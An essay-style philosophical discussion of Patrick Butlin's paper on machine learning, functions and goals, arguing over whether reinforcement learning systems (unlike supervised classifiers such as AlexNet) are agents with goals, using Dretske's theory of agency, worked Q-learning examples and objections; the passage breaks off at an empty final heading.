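# Patrick Butlin's "Machine Learning, Functions and Goals": do learning systems have goals?

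## The question and its background: functions, two kinds of learning, and Dretske's theory of agency

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Croatian Journal of Philosophy, 2022, volume 22, issue 66, pages 351–370), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that some machines are agents with goals and that others, which may be just as capable, are not. He considers two standard methods of machine learning, the branch of computing in which systems acquire their behaviour from data or feedback. He concludes that reinforcement learning produces agents, while supervised learning produces systems that perform functions but have no goals. Researchers already call reinforcement learning systems "agents", and Butlin wants to show that they are right to.

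The paper is about minimal agency: the line between the simplest agents and things that are not agents at all. Human beings make plans, work together, feel emotions and reflect on their own motives, but Butlin thinks none of this is essential to being an agent. So to call a game-playing program an agent in this sense is not to credit it with feelings or self-knowledge. (A follow-up, Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, makes a stronger claim for some systems, that they act for reasons. The 2022 paper stays with the lower threshold.)

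### Functions, norms and the heart

Butlin begins with norms, which apply to more than agents. He uses the word in a non-moral sense, for any non-arbitrary standard by which an activity goes well or badly. A heart's activity is subject to a norm because the heart can beat well or badly. A glacier also interacts with its surroundings, but it isn't supposed to do anything to them, so it is subject to no norm and does not fail if it melts. Agents must be subject to norms, since their activity can succeed or fail. But being subject to a norm is not enough to make something an agent, because the heart is not one.

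In the philosophy of biology, the usual explanation of the heart's norm is the selected-effects theory. On this theory, a feature's function is the effect for which it was selected, and that effect explains why the feature exists. Hearts exist today because past hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them survive and reproduce. Hearts also make a thumping sound, which Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, uses as an example of an accidental effect that a theory of functions must distinguish from pumping. The theory also allows for malfunction. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because it owes its existence to hearts that could.

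In *Teleology*, Tugby (2024) calls this the dominant theory among philosophers of biology but doubts that it covers every function. Sea turtles dig holes for their eggs with their flippers, and digging now seems to be one of the flippers' functions, whatever natural selection first shaped them to do. Butlin's argument can allow exceptions of this kind because it requires only the more modest idea that a thing's past can set a standard for what it does now. That idea can apply to machines because they can have a history of learning.

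Goals also bring norms. If an agent is pursuing a goal, we can assess each thing it does by whether it helps or hinders that pursuit. Butlin therefore treats having a function and having a goal as two different ways of being subject to norms, and asks what a system needs beyond a function to have a goal.

### Supervised learning and reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, the trainer supplies a set of examples, each an input paired with the correct output. For a spam filter, the inputs might be emails and the outputs the labels "spam" and "not spam". Formally, the examples are pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (x_N, y_N), where each y = f(x) for some unknown function f. The system has to find a function h that approximates f.

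Butlin points out that the feedback in this arrangement specifies the correct output for the input the system has just received, and that the system's outputs do not affect its later inputs. The examples form an unordered set, and the filter's classification of one email does not affect which email comes next.

Reinforcement learning differs on both counts. After each output the system receives a reward, which here means only a number (positive, negative or zero) and does not indicate which output would have been best. The next input, called a state, depends with some probability on the previous state and on what the system just did. For example, when a program learning a video game presses a button, the score changes or stays the same, and a new screen appears, partly as a result of the button press.

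The system has to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing an output in each state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over an episode, a run of successive inputs and outputs. It may not be the policy that collects the most reward at the next step.

(There is a third class of methods, unsupervised learning, which Butlin leaves aside.)

Agency seems to belong with reinforcement learning. Animals face problems of the same general form as reinforcement learning systems, and psychologists and neuroscientists use ideas from reinforcement learning to explain how humans and other animals learn what is valuable and choose what to do. Spam filters and translation tools, by contrast, do not seem like agents. To support this impression, Butlin needs a theory of agency abstract enough to apply to machines.

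### Dretske's three conditions

Butlin chooses Fred Dretske's theory of agency, set out most fully in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Dretske was trying to solve a problem about reasons, which Lockery and Stich (1989) introduce in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* with the example of a man called Fred who walks into the kitchen. We would ordinarily explain this by saying that he wants a drink and believes he can get one there. But his legs move because nerve impulses make his muscles contract. If biology can explain all of that, it is unclear what is left for the belief to explain.

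Dretske's answer depends on distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. Lockery and Stich illustrate the distinction with a friend's garage door that opens by itself on a warm afternoon. The triggering cause is the rise in temperature, which bent a metal strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit and starting the motor. The structuring cause is whatever explains why the system is arranged so that this trigger produces this movement. Perhaps the friend connected the thermostat to the garage door, rather than to the furnace, after finding that opening the door cools the house. Dretske thinks beliefs explain behaviour by explaining how we came to be wired as we are.

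For Dretske an action is behaviour that thought governs. Butlin boils the theory down to three conditions. An output of type B is an action when:

1. internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment;
2. the system learns to produce outputs of type B when it is in an R-state;
3. this learning happens in part because R-states correlate with E.

An output counts as an action if an R-state causes it through the connection that learning set up, and a system is an agent if it performs actions.

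Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A certain state of the bird's visual system correlates with red pellets being in view. While exploring, the bird happens to peck at some red pellets, and they taste good. It gradually comes to peck whenever its visual system is in that state, so it has learned to produce the output selectively. The correlation helps to explain this learning, because if the visual state had occurred independently of the pellets, pecking in that state would not have reliably led to food, and no connection between the state and pecking would have formed.

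The last of these steps matters most to Dretske. It isn't enough for a state about red pellets to cause the pecking, because it might do so for reasons unrelated to what it is about. In the bird's case, what the state is about depends on the correlation, which also helped to build the connection. So the bird pecks because of the content of its state, and Dretske is willing to call that state a belief that there are red pellets in front of it.

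"Belief" is a strong word for this. Lockery and Stich found that Dretske's picture of conditioning agreed quite well with what neurobiologists then knew, but concluded that it was a poor model of human belief. That conclusion matters little here, because Butlin wants an account of the simplest agents.

### Why must an agent learn?

A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with low temperature and causes it to turn on the heating. The flowers of the scarlet gilia, a plant that Dretske discusses, change colour at the height of summer, so the plant must contain some state that correlates with the season and causes the change. Few people would call either of them an agent, and Dretske can exclude both because neither learned its behaviour.

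Comparing the thermostat and the plant with the bird shows what learning adds. An engineer connected the thermostat's metal strip to the heater because the strip indicates temperature. The correlation therefore helps explain the wiring, but through the engineer's beliefs and purposes. Dretske argues, in a passage Bauer quotes, that the plant would change colour whether or not this attracted pollinators. The bird, by contrast, would not have taken to red pellets if they had tasted foul.

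This is true of a single plant in a single summer, but over many generations the colour change may well have spread because it attracted pollinators. In that case, its success is part of the reason why today's plants change colour. Dennett (1991) pressed an objection of this sort in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*. As Butlin reports it, it is not clear why learning has to establish the relationship between environment, internal state and behaviour, when evolution or design could establish it too.

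Butlin gives two replies and does not claim that they settle the matter. The first is that without the learning requirement, plants and thermostats would be agents. Butlin rightly calls this reply simple but unsatisfying, since it relies on the verdict we want without explaining why that verdict is correct. The second is that agents should be autonomous, meaning that what they do should not depend too heavily on information their designers put into them. Dung (2024) similarly suggests in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that if a system's dispositions are mostly built in, its designer still largely controls what it does. But Dung treats autonomy as one of five dimensions of agency, along which a system can score higher or lower, so this suggestion does not establish that a system must learn in order to be an agent at all.

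Two papers give other grounds for doubt. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, imagines someone who has existed for exactly five minutes. Ludwig says we would happily explain this person's behaviour by citing their reasons, though there is no history of learning for those reasons to refer to. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) replies to an article in which Dretske denied that genuine artificial intelligence is possible, arguing that intelligence has to be learned and that nothing artificial is a product of learning. The reply suggests that engineers could load a machine in advance with internal states that are bound to become representations once the machine is in use.

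Butlin finds Dretske's denial surprising, because *Explaining Behavior* itself mentions learning in artificial neural networks. Someone who builds a learning machine need not build in what it will learn. Butlin grants Dretske the requirement in order to raise a different objection, that the theory is too permissive even with the requirement in place.

### AlexNet

The counterexample is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 and one of the systems that established deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. AlexNet learned to sort images into 1,000 categories by supervised learning. In training, it receives an image, assigns a probability to each category, and then receives the correct label. An algorithm calculates how much each of the network's connection strengths, or weights, contributed to the error and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. After training on many images,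 the network usually gives the correct category the highest probability.

Butlin argues first that this really is learning. The system changes in a systematic way in response to feedback, the changes improve its performance, and its designers built it to change like this. Then the three conditions:

- Correlation. After some training, a certain pattern of activity inside the network tends to occur when the image shows a panda.
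- Learned output. The network has learned to give "panda" a high probability, and other categories a low one, when that pattern occurs.
- Learning because of the correlation. Training tends to preserve the weights through which the pattern leads to the answer "panda", and it does so because the pattern goes with pictures of pandas.

By Dretske's standard, then, AlexNet is an agent and labelling a picture is an action. Butlin thinks this is plainly wrong. AlexNet performs the function of classifying images, as the heart performs the function of pumping blood, but it pursues no goal, so the theory needs amending.

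A defender of Dretske might object to the third step, though I would not put much weight on the objection. Dretske describes learning as recruitment, in which the animal already has a state that indicates something and learning makes that state control a movement. AlexNet starts with no panda pattern and develops the pattern and its connection to the answer together, so the correlation between the pattern and pandas may seem to come too late to explain anything. But training proceeds in very small steps. A pattern that correlates only loosely with pandas can already affect how the weights are adjusted next, and this repeats until the correlation is strong.

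A better reply starts from Dretske's account of desire, which goes with his account of belief but is missing from Butlin's three conditions. As Ludwig explains, to desire a stimulus is to have a tendency to form a connection between an internal indicator and a movement when the movement results in that stimulus. For the bird, the stimulus is the taste of the pellet. It is hard to find an equivalent for AlexNet, because the correct label arrives whatever the network answers. Even if one says that AlexNet "desires" a small error, since the size of the error does depend on its output, it learns differently from the bird. The bird has to peck before it can find out that pecking brings a pellet, whereas the correct label pushes AlexNet towards "panda" even if "panda" has never been its favoured answer. A defender can reasonably say that AlexNet has the beliefs but lacks the desires.

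A small change to the example brings the problem back. A classifier might never be told the right label and instead receive a point for each correct answer. Its points result from its answers, so it has something to desire in Dretske's sense. But it still labels one picture at a time, and its answers don't affect which picture comes next. If AlexNet pursues no goal, it is hard to see why this system would.

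The remaining option is to accept the result and call AlexNet a very simple agent. Butlin's comparison with the heart does not rule this out. It shows that performing a function is not sufficient for agency, but AlexNet, unlike the heart, also learns to respond selectively to its inputs. The counterexample therefore rests on the judgement that AlexNet has no goal, which a defender of Dretske's theory can reject. But Dretske's case against the thermostat relies on the same kind of judgement, so anyone who sets such judgements aside for AlexNet will need another answer to Dennett.

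Butlin's judgement would be more convincing if a principled difference supported it, and another critique of Dretske hints at where to find one. *Content, intention, and explanation* grants for the sake of argument that Dretske's theory accounts for single pieces of behaviour, but argues that it has difficulty with longer sequences, whose parts make sense because they contribute to reaching a goal. AlexNet's answers never form such a sequence. Butlin's amendment starts from this difference and asks whether a system's learning is sensitive to what its outputs make possible later.

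## The instrumental view: learning which outputs lead to later reward

Butlin calls his amended theory the instrumental view. An output has instrumental value when it contributes to later success, for instance by taking the system to a state where more reward is available. On the instrumental view, something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, and it does so because of a process that includes learning.
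2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. This means that information about input-output-input contingencies influences the process, and that the process functions to promote a specific form of feedback over episodes of interaction.

An input-output-input contingency is a fact about which state usually follows when a system produces a given output in a given state. In reinforcement learning, feedback takes the form of reward.

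Butlin combines learning and instrumentality into one requirement on the learning process. The learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, so that the system comes to produce an output because the output contributes to doing well over an episode. A system could have both features without meeting this requirement. AlexNet learned its answers, but they don't affect which picture comes next. A robot with a pre-programmed route through one particular maze makes each turn because of where it leads, but it has learned nothing. If we bolted AlexNet onto the robot, the combined machine would have both features, but it still wouldn't have learned to make any turn because of where the turn leads.

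### How Q-learning passes credit back

Butlin's main example is DQN (Deep Q-Network), a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games at a human level from the screen pixels and the score. It uses Q-learning, keeping an estimate, Q(s, a), for each state s and output a, of the expected total reward from producing a in s and then continuing to play. Except when exploring, it picks the output with the highest estimate.

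Nobody gives the system the true values. After each output it observes only the immediate reward and the next state, and it uses them to calculate an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the output that currently has the highest estimate in s′. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much weight later reward gets. The first two terms add up to a new estimate of a's value, based on what followed a. Subtracting the old estimate gives the error. The system adjusts the old estimate by a fraction of this error, and that fraction is called the step size.

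A small example, with illustrative numbers that are not Butlin's, shows the effect. In state s1 the system can choose a3, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or a2, which gives no reward and leads to state s2. In s2 it can choose a4, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9 and the step size is 0.5.

Suppose the system tries a2 and then a4. The error for a2 is 0, because a2 brought no reward and the estimates for outputs in s2 are still 0. The error for a4 is 10, so its estimate rises to 5. On the second pass a2 again brings no reward, but s2 now has an output with an estimate of 5. The error for a2 is therefore 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and its estimate rises to 2.25.

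| Passes along a2 then a4 | Q(s1, a2) | Q(s2, a4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| In the limit | 9 | 10 |

The estimate for a3 can never rise above 1, so the system learns to give up an immediate reward for a larger one later. If γ were 0, the value of the next state would have no effect on the estimates, so the estimate for a2 would stay at 0 and the system would come to prefer a3.

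Butlin does not discuss a learner with γ = 0, but it seems to fail his second condition. Its outputs affect its later inputs and it learns from reward, but the next state has no influence on what it learns. A learner with γ = 0.05 would take the later reward into account, settle on a value of 0.5 for a2, and also choose a3 in s1. Although both learners make the same choice, only the one with γ = 0.05 is an agent on the instrumental view.

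### Which learners are agents?

Q-learning is a model-free method, so the system does not record which states follow which. R-Max is a model-based method that keeps one table of the states to expect after each output and another of the rewards. To choose an output, it adds up the predicted rewards for every possible sequence of outputs up to a fixed length, then produces the first output of the sequence with the highest total. In the example, an R-Max system that looked two steps ahead would compare a total of 10 with a total of 1 and choose a2. Butlin counts such systems as agents because they learned their tables and use them to choose outputs for their consequences. Both methods lead the system to choose a2 because of the later reward, though Q-learning does this by carrying credit backwards along a sequence rather than by predicting rewards forwards.

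In Monte Carlo control, the link to later states is much less explicit. The system plays many complete episodes with a fixed policy and records how much reward followed each output in each state. It averages these totals, changes its policy to favour the outputs with higher averages, and repeats. In the example, it would find that episodes through a2 bring 10 and episodes through a3 bring 1, without recording that a2 leads to s2. Butlin still counts the system as an agent, because the state that a2 leads to affects the total reward, and the system learns from that total.

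However, Butlin argues that systems that solve bandit problems are not generally agents. In these problems, a system faces something like a row of slot machines and has to learn which one pays best. Pulling a lever doesn't change the state of the environment, so the system can collect as much reward as possible without exploiting any effect of its outputs on later inputs. For the same reason, the image classifier that learns from points instead of labels is not an agent.

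Butlin's verdicts on Monte Carlo control and bandits together imply that the same program can produce an agent in one environment and a non-agent in another. A Monte Carlo program adds up reward over the rest of an episode, so if every episode lasted one step, it would be a bandit system. This is consistent with his claims, which are about particular systems rather than algorithms. But it means we can't always tell from the algorithm whether a system is an agent, even though he describes sensitivity to instrumental value as "built into the algorithm" in reinforcement learning.

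A planner also works out the best policy from a model, but its programmer supplies the model. Butlin says that planning alone is not enough for agency, because it involves no learning and planners have little autonomy. Dretske's learning requirement is hardest to accept here. An R-Max system that has finished filling in its tables and a planner whose programmer typed in the same tables could run the same search and choose the same outputs, yet only the R-Max system would be an agent. Dung agrees with Butlin that planning must involve learning, on the grounds that a system whose knowledge of instrumental relations is all hard-wired is inflexible because it cannot learn new ones.

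Flexibility can't be Butlin's reason, though, because he thinks a system can still be an agent after it has stopped learning. Engineers often train a system until it performs well enough and then freeze its policy. Butlin counts an output as an action if the system produces it because of a learning process that was sensitive to instrumental value. A system therefore becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does, and it remains one when the learning ends. An alternative is to define agents as things with the capacity to learn in the right way. On that definition, a frozen system would no longer be an agent, and an untrained one that chose at random would already be one. Butlin sees some attraction in this alternative but prefers to begin with actions. He points out that a theory of agency needs an account of action anyway, since not everything an agent does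 is an action. He also wants a system's history to ground the norms that apply to it.

### A supervised copy of an agent

If we know what a reinforcement learning system does in each state, we can use supervised learning to train another system to do the same. Butlin holds that the copy is not an agent, however closely its behaviour matches.

Engineers build copies of roughly this kind. Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, trained DQN systems on Atari games, froze them, and stored the screens from their play together with their Q-values. They then trained new networks to reproduce the frozen systems' preferences among outputs. Across ten games, copies a quarter of the size outscored the originals on average, and copies a fifteenth of the size did about as well as the originals. A full-sized copy got 95% of the original's score at Breakout but 155% at Q\*bert,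 so it must have been playing Q\*bert differently. Butlin's imagined copy matches its original more closely, but it learns in the same way.

DQN learns from records that each contain a state, an output, a reward and the next state, whereas the copy's records contain only a state and the teacher's Q-values for it. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a copy can in principle learn from any collection of states, however they were reached. In some methods, such as DAGGER, which Rusu and colleagues mention, the copy's own play generates some of the training data, so its outputs affect its later inputs. But the teacher still supplies the right answer for each state, and the copy does not learn from what its outputs lead to. Butlin's reasoning would exclude this copy too, because he says AlexNet's learning method could not exploit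 the effects of its outputs even if there were any.

For Butlin, instrumental value explains what a copy does only because it helps explain where the training data came from. But the data can carry a lot of information about instrumental value. In the example, a copy might learn from the values 9 for a2 and 1 for a3. The 9 reflects what a2 leads to, so information about input-output-input contingencies indirectly influences the copy's learning. The rest of the second condition excludes the copy, because the copy's training functions to match the teacher's answer in each state rather than to promote reward over episodes.

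This assumes that only the copy's own training counts. If we include the teacher's training, the copy's outputs also come from a process that is sensitive to instrumental value. And an agent need not always have done the learning itself. Suppose an engineer duplicates a frozen DQN's weights and runs them on another computer. It would be strange to call the original an agent but not the duplicate. Butlin could reply that the duplicate inherits weights that reward shaped, whereas the supervised copy has new weights shaped by the teacher's answers. That difference is real, but it is not obvious why it should decide which of them is an agent.

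### Should present workings decide instead?

An alternative is to ignore a system's history and look at what happens inside it when it produces an output. *Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes that agents are systems that would act differently if they "knew" that the world worked differently, which does not mention reward or a particular kind of learning. A frozen player and its supervised copy seem to get the same result on this test. Neither can adapt any further as it stands. If engineers retrained both under new rules, both would change, though the copy would change only after its teacher. Dung also thinks an account of agency should be somewhat neutral about where agency comes from.

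Butlin replies that accounts based on how a system currently works have trouble telling AlexNet and DQN apart. Each passes an image through the layers of a network and picks the output with the highest number, without much reasoning. But AlexNet outputs "panda" because that was the correct label for similar pictures, while DQN presses a button because doing so led to higher scores later. In this respect DQN resembles R-Max, even though R-Max does reason before it acts.

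This reply won't persuade someone who is willing to say that DQN isn't an agent either. On that view, DQN has a large collection of learned reflexes, and agency begins with systems like R-Max that work out the consequences of their outputs. Butlin's comparison gives us a reason to group DQN with R-Max. But a frozen DQN has at least as much in common with its supervised copy, and Butlin counts only the frozen DQN as an agent.

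Some networks also do more reasoning than their training method would suggest. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a bad push can make the level unsolvable. The network has no explicit model of the game. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from its internal activity whether the player would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. These predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network sometimes dropped a route that wouldn't work and formed another, and the researchers could steer the player by changing the plan inside the network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that the network in the chess program Leela also looks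 ahead in certain positions, even without the program's usual search.

An account based on how a system works now can easily separate the Sokoban player from AlexNet. It may still be hard to apply to DQN, because the Sokoban player goes through several rounds of internal computation before each move, which made planning more likely to be found there than in DQN.

These findings also challenge Butlin's view, since a supervised copy might learn to plan too. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a network trained by supervised learning to approximate the chess engine Stockfish. It played at grandmaster level against people online, though it did not fully match Stockfish. Good play doesn't prove that the network looks ahead, but suppose a copy did compare the consequences of its possible moves and choose the best. Butlin would probably still deny that it was an agent,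 because he says that looking ahead merely to predict the next word better would not make a language model an agent. That would be hard to defend, since this copy would work more like R-Max than DQN does.

Butlin's reply therefore only partly succeeds. It identifies a real difference between AlexNet and DQN that we would miss if we looked only at how they compute a single output. But it doesn't show that this difference should outweigh everything a copy shares with its original, and that claim becomes less plausible the more planning the copy does.

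### Swampman

If agency depends on history, something with no history can't be an agent, whatever it is like now. The standard example is Donald Davidson's swampman, an exact physical replica of a living man that forms when particles collide by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that swampman would not immediately be an agent. Ludwig's five-minute-old person is the same kind of case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes two ways of defending verdicts like Butlin's, in a debate about whether swampman's thoughts have any content. One is to weaken the intuition that they do. Dretske imagined that a storm in a junkyard produced a replica of his old car, except that the needle of the "fuel gauge" did not respond to fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to measure anything, so it isn't failing at anything, though we might be tempted to call it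 broken. The other way is to deny that the intuition matters. Water is H₂O, and an imaginary liquid that merely looked like water would not refute this. Similarly, a theory of what thoughts really are need not fit every imaginary being that seems to have them.

*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an online essay about meaning, argues that ignoring history also has an unwelcome consequence. If present structure is enough for meaning, gas particles that happen to spell out "1+1=2" mean something. The essay also suggests that swampman's brain would soon start adjusting his thoughts to his surroundings, which would give those thoughts a history. Butlin's word "immediately" allows for the possibility that swampman could become an agent gradually, as a new reinforcement learning system does.

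One could accept Butlin's verdict on swampman and reject his verdict on supervised copies. A theory of agency can perhaps ignore swampman, who would be a miracle, but engineers have been making supervised copies since at least 2015. A copy's skill is also no accident, because it comes from a teacher that learned from reward. Someone could therefore agree that agency requires a history of learning, deny that swampman is an agent, and still say that the copy has the right kind of history through its teacher.

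### Acting for reasons

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (*Mind & Language*, print 2024), Butlin assumes that agency comes in a range of forms and argues that artificial reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He thinks we can reasonably say that those that use a model of the environment to search forward can also act for reasons. As Dung reports the argument, such a system represents which states will follow its outputs and how valuable those states are, so it represents facts that count in favour of an output, given its goals, and acts on them.

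Suppose that a Q-learning system and an R-Max system have both fully learned the two-state example, and then a4 stops giving reward. With the same settings as before, the Q-learning system chooses a2 six more times before its estimate for a2 drops below 1 and it switches to a3. The R-Max system switches as soon as its table shows that a4 gives no reward. Its model represents the fact that made a2 worth choosing, that a2 leads to a state where a reward of 10 is available, whereas the Q-learning system has only its estimate of 9 for a2.

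Dung objects that this amounts to goal-directed control, which psychologists contrast with habit, and that philosophers usually think acting for reasons requires more. Dung suggests that a system would act for reasons if it had beliefs and could reflect on its reasons and then endorse or revise them, but leaves open whether there are less demanding ways to qualify. Both standards depend on how a system chooses as well as how it learned. The Sokoban player is hard to classify even by Butlin's more lenient standard, because it has no explicit model of the game but appears to search for a route before it moves.

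## From functions to goals, and the deflationary replies

The instrumental view picks out which systems are agents. Butlin also wants to explain why agents are subject to norms of a special kind, and for this he turns to the comparison with natural selection. His argument has four premises:

1. Natural selection creates norms. Traits persist in a population because of their effects, and the effect that explains why a trait persists sets the standard for whether it works well or badly.
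2. Learning from feedback also creates norms, because it too preserves features of a system on account of their effects.
3. Some learning also uses information about which inputs and rewards follow the system's outputs. We can then explain some of those outputs by their contribution to reward over an episode, and the resulting norm applies to what the whole system does.
4. A norm of this kind is a goal.

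Reinforcement learning fits premise 3, but supervised learning does not. So DQN has the goal of getting as much reward as possible over an episode, while AlexNet only has parts with functions. Butlin intends "has a goal" and "is an agent" to apply to exactly the same systems.

Butlin also does not use "goal" to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or to mark the contrast psychologists draw between goal-directed behaviour and habit. A system that runs entirely on what a psychologist would call habits could still have a goal in his sense.

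### The analogy between selection and learning

Butlin identifies five elements that norm-creating processes of selection and learning share.

| Element | A population under natural selection | A reinforcement learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Entity with features that can persist or change | The population, with its traits | The program, with its weights or estimates |
| Environment | The habitat | The game |
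| Inputs | The conditions facing each new generation | The current state, such as a screen |
| Outputs | What the organisms' traits do to their surroundings | Button presses |
| Feedback | How many offspring the organisms leave | The reward and the next state |

In both selection and learning, feedback determines which features persist. Butlin admits that the analogy is imperfect. For instance, selection changes how common a trait is across many organisms, whereas learning modifies a single system.

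AlexNet has the five elements too, although its outputs hardly affect its environment. By premise 2, the weights that help it recognise pandas therefore have functions. Only premise 3 distinguishes it from DQN, whose feedback includes the next state.

### The leaking gas hose

Premise 2 would be easy to defend if something had a function whenever it persisted because of its effects. Larry Wright proposed roughly this theory of functions in 1973. Christopher Boorse replied in 1976 with the example of a leak in a gas hose. The gas poisons anyone who tries to repair the hose, so the leak persists because of its effects. But poisoning people isn't the leak's function, and the leak would not be malfunctioning if the gas became harmless.

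Butlin's response follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who names particular processes that create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback, rather than looking for one general principle that excludes the leak. Shea chooses these processes because they build complex systems that bring about outcomes robustly, often by using internal representations of the world, whereas the leak is not part of any such development. In a short summary of his theory, he adds that these processes help explain why such systems arise systematically in nature.

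Shea aims to justify talk of representation in cognitive science. Butlin is not concerned with representation, so he needs to say which parts of Shea's account apply to machines. He points out that learning from feedback also produces complex adaptations that build on one another. He adds that in all real cases the capacity to learn has its own function, given by evolution or a designer, which makes him more confident that learning creates norms.

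A harder version of Boorse's case tests this answer. Suppose a building has a hundred leaks, some of poisonous gas and some of harmless gas. Repairers fix the harmless ones but collapse before they can fix the others, so after a year almost every remaining leak is poisonous. The leaks have been sorted, in a sense, yet poisoning people still doesn't seem to be their function. Butlin can agree, because no leak becomes better at poisoning and none builds on an earlier one. In Q-learning, by contrast, the estimate for a2 can rise only after the estimate for a4 has risen. Premise 2 can therefore be defended against this case, but the defence relies on cumulative adaptation, and Butlin doesn't say how much adaptation is enough. A device that tunes a single dial by feedback would be a borderline case.

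### Could a population have a goal?

Butlin proposes a test of his account but leaves it for later work. It would count in his favour if most animals turned out to be agents while most other organisms, populations and parts of organisms did not.

Populations are a difficult case because they already have the five elements, and their outputs can affect their later inputs. For example, beavers build dams, which create ponds. If the dam-builders' descendants inherit the ponds and leave more offspring as a result, dam-building spreads partly because of what it makes possible later. This looks rather like Monte Carlo control, which Butlin counts as sufficient for agency.

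However, natural selection often fails to give credit for later benefits. Suppose a trait makes some grazing animals eat less, so that the grass recovers. Animals without the trait share the recovered grass and leave more offspring, so the trait may die out and the whole population may starve. A Monte Carlo system would credit eating less with the later grass, because the same system collects all the reward.

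Butlin has another reply, because the instrumental view requires a process that *functions* to promote a form of feedback. Garson argues in *The Functional Sense of Mechanism* that natural selection probably serves no function. If so, a population fails the condition. But later in the paper, Butlin requires only that the changes follow rules which make greater reward more likely in most environments. He would do better to keep the stricter wording. He could also exclude populations because they don't learn, but his introduction allows for goals that come from a history of "learning or selection".

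### Is a goal only a complicated function?

A critic could accept the first three premises and reject the fourth. DQN's policy persisted because it brought in reward, so getting reward is the policy's function, just as pumping blood is the heart's. On this view, calling that function a "goal" adds nothing.

Butlin can reply that we use the two norms to judge different things. A function belongs to a feature, such as a set of weights, while a goal belongs to a whole system, because the whole system interacts with the environment over an episode and we judge each output by its contribution to the sequence. In the two-state example from the last section, a2 would become a mistake if the later reward disappeared, even though its immediate effect would be the same. In image classification, by contrast, "panda" is the right label for a picture of a panda whatever picture comes next.

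This is a real difference, but functions can involve sequences too. When a spider spins a web by instinct, each thread is a step towards catching flies later, and natural selection favoured the whole routine because it caught flies. A defender of the selected-effects theory can describe all of this in terms of functions. DQN differs from the spider in that it learned its routine. So premise 4 depends on the learning requirement, which Butlin takes from Dretske without fully defending.

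Some philosophers explain functions in terms of goals. According to *Rethinking Biological Functions*, organisms spend energy and resources pursuing goals, and the heart's function is its regular contribution to them. If that is right, a goal can't be just a complicated function, because there would be no functions without goals. But this view would not help Butlin much, because he would have to give up premise 1, which bases functions on selection alone. Many things that aren't agents in his sense would also have goals, such as plants, which spend energy on surviving and growing.

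The critic can therefore call DQN's norm a special kind of function. The name matters little, as long as the critic accepts that the norm applies to the whole system and covers sequences of outputs.

### Do goals depend on who is describing the system?

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We can work from its physical properties, from how it is designed, or from the beliefs and desires it ought to have if it is rational. The last, which he called the intentional stance, is often the easiest way to predict a chess program, which we can expect to make good moves because it "wants" to win. On a deflationary reading, having a goal is nothing more than being conveniently predictable in this way. DQN and its supervised copy would then have the same goals, because the same predictions work for both. AlexNet might have a goal too, since we can predict most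 of its answers by assuming that it wants to label the picture correctly.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference. They begin with four conditions, taken largely from a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal or norm, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that applying each condition involves an arbitrary choice. For example, a frozen policy counts as adaptive if adapting means producing different outputs in different states, but not if it means changing how the system responds to the same state.

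The most important argument here is that we can attribute goals to almost anything. We can say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20° has the goal of setting the room to 20°, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A formal version of this problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out from a system's behaviour what reward it is maximising. A reward that is zero whatever the system does fits any behaviour, because it makes every output equally good. Researchers have to add further assumptions, such as a preference for simpler reward functions, to narrow down the answers.

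Abel and colleagues do not discuss Butlin, but his appeal to history helps with this problem. An engineer doesn't have to infer DQN's reward from how it plays, because the reward was part of its training. The history also rules out a reward that is always zero. In the two-state example all the estimates start at 0, so if every reward had been 0, every error would have been 0 too and the system would have learned nothing. The rock and the broken thermostat haven't learned anything that could give them a goal.

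Butlin says that goals belong to whole systems, so he still needs to say where a system ends. Abel and colleagues report an example from Nan Jiang in which we can draw an agent's boundary around a whole neural network or around only its last few layers. Butlin also has to decide how far back a system's history goes, as the supervised copy showed. And the training doesn't settle whether DQN's goal is to score points or to increase the number in the computer's memory that records them, since the two always went up together.

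Talk of goals can be meaningful even if it depends on a frame of reference. A car's speed depends on whether we measure it from the roadside or from a passing train, but there is a right answer in each case. Similarly, on Butlin's account, there is a right answer about a system's goals once we settle what counts as the system and its history. We can still ask why history should matter so much, but that is a question about which frame to use. Abel and colleagues themselves say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

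### Whose norms are they?

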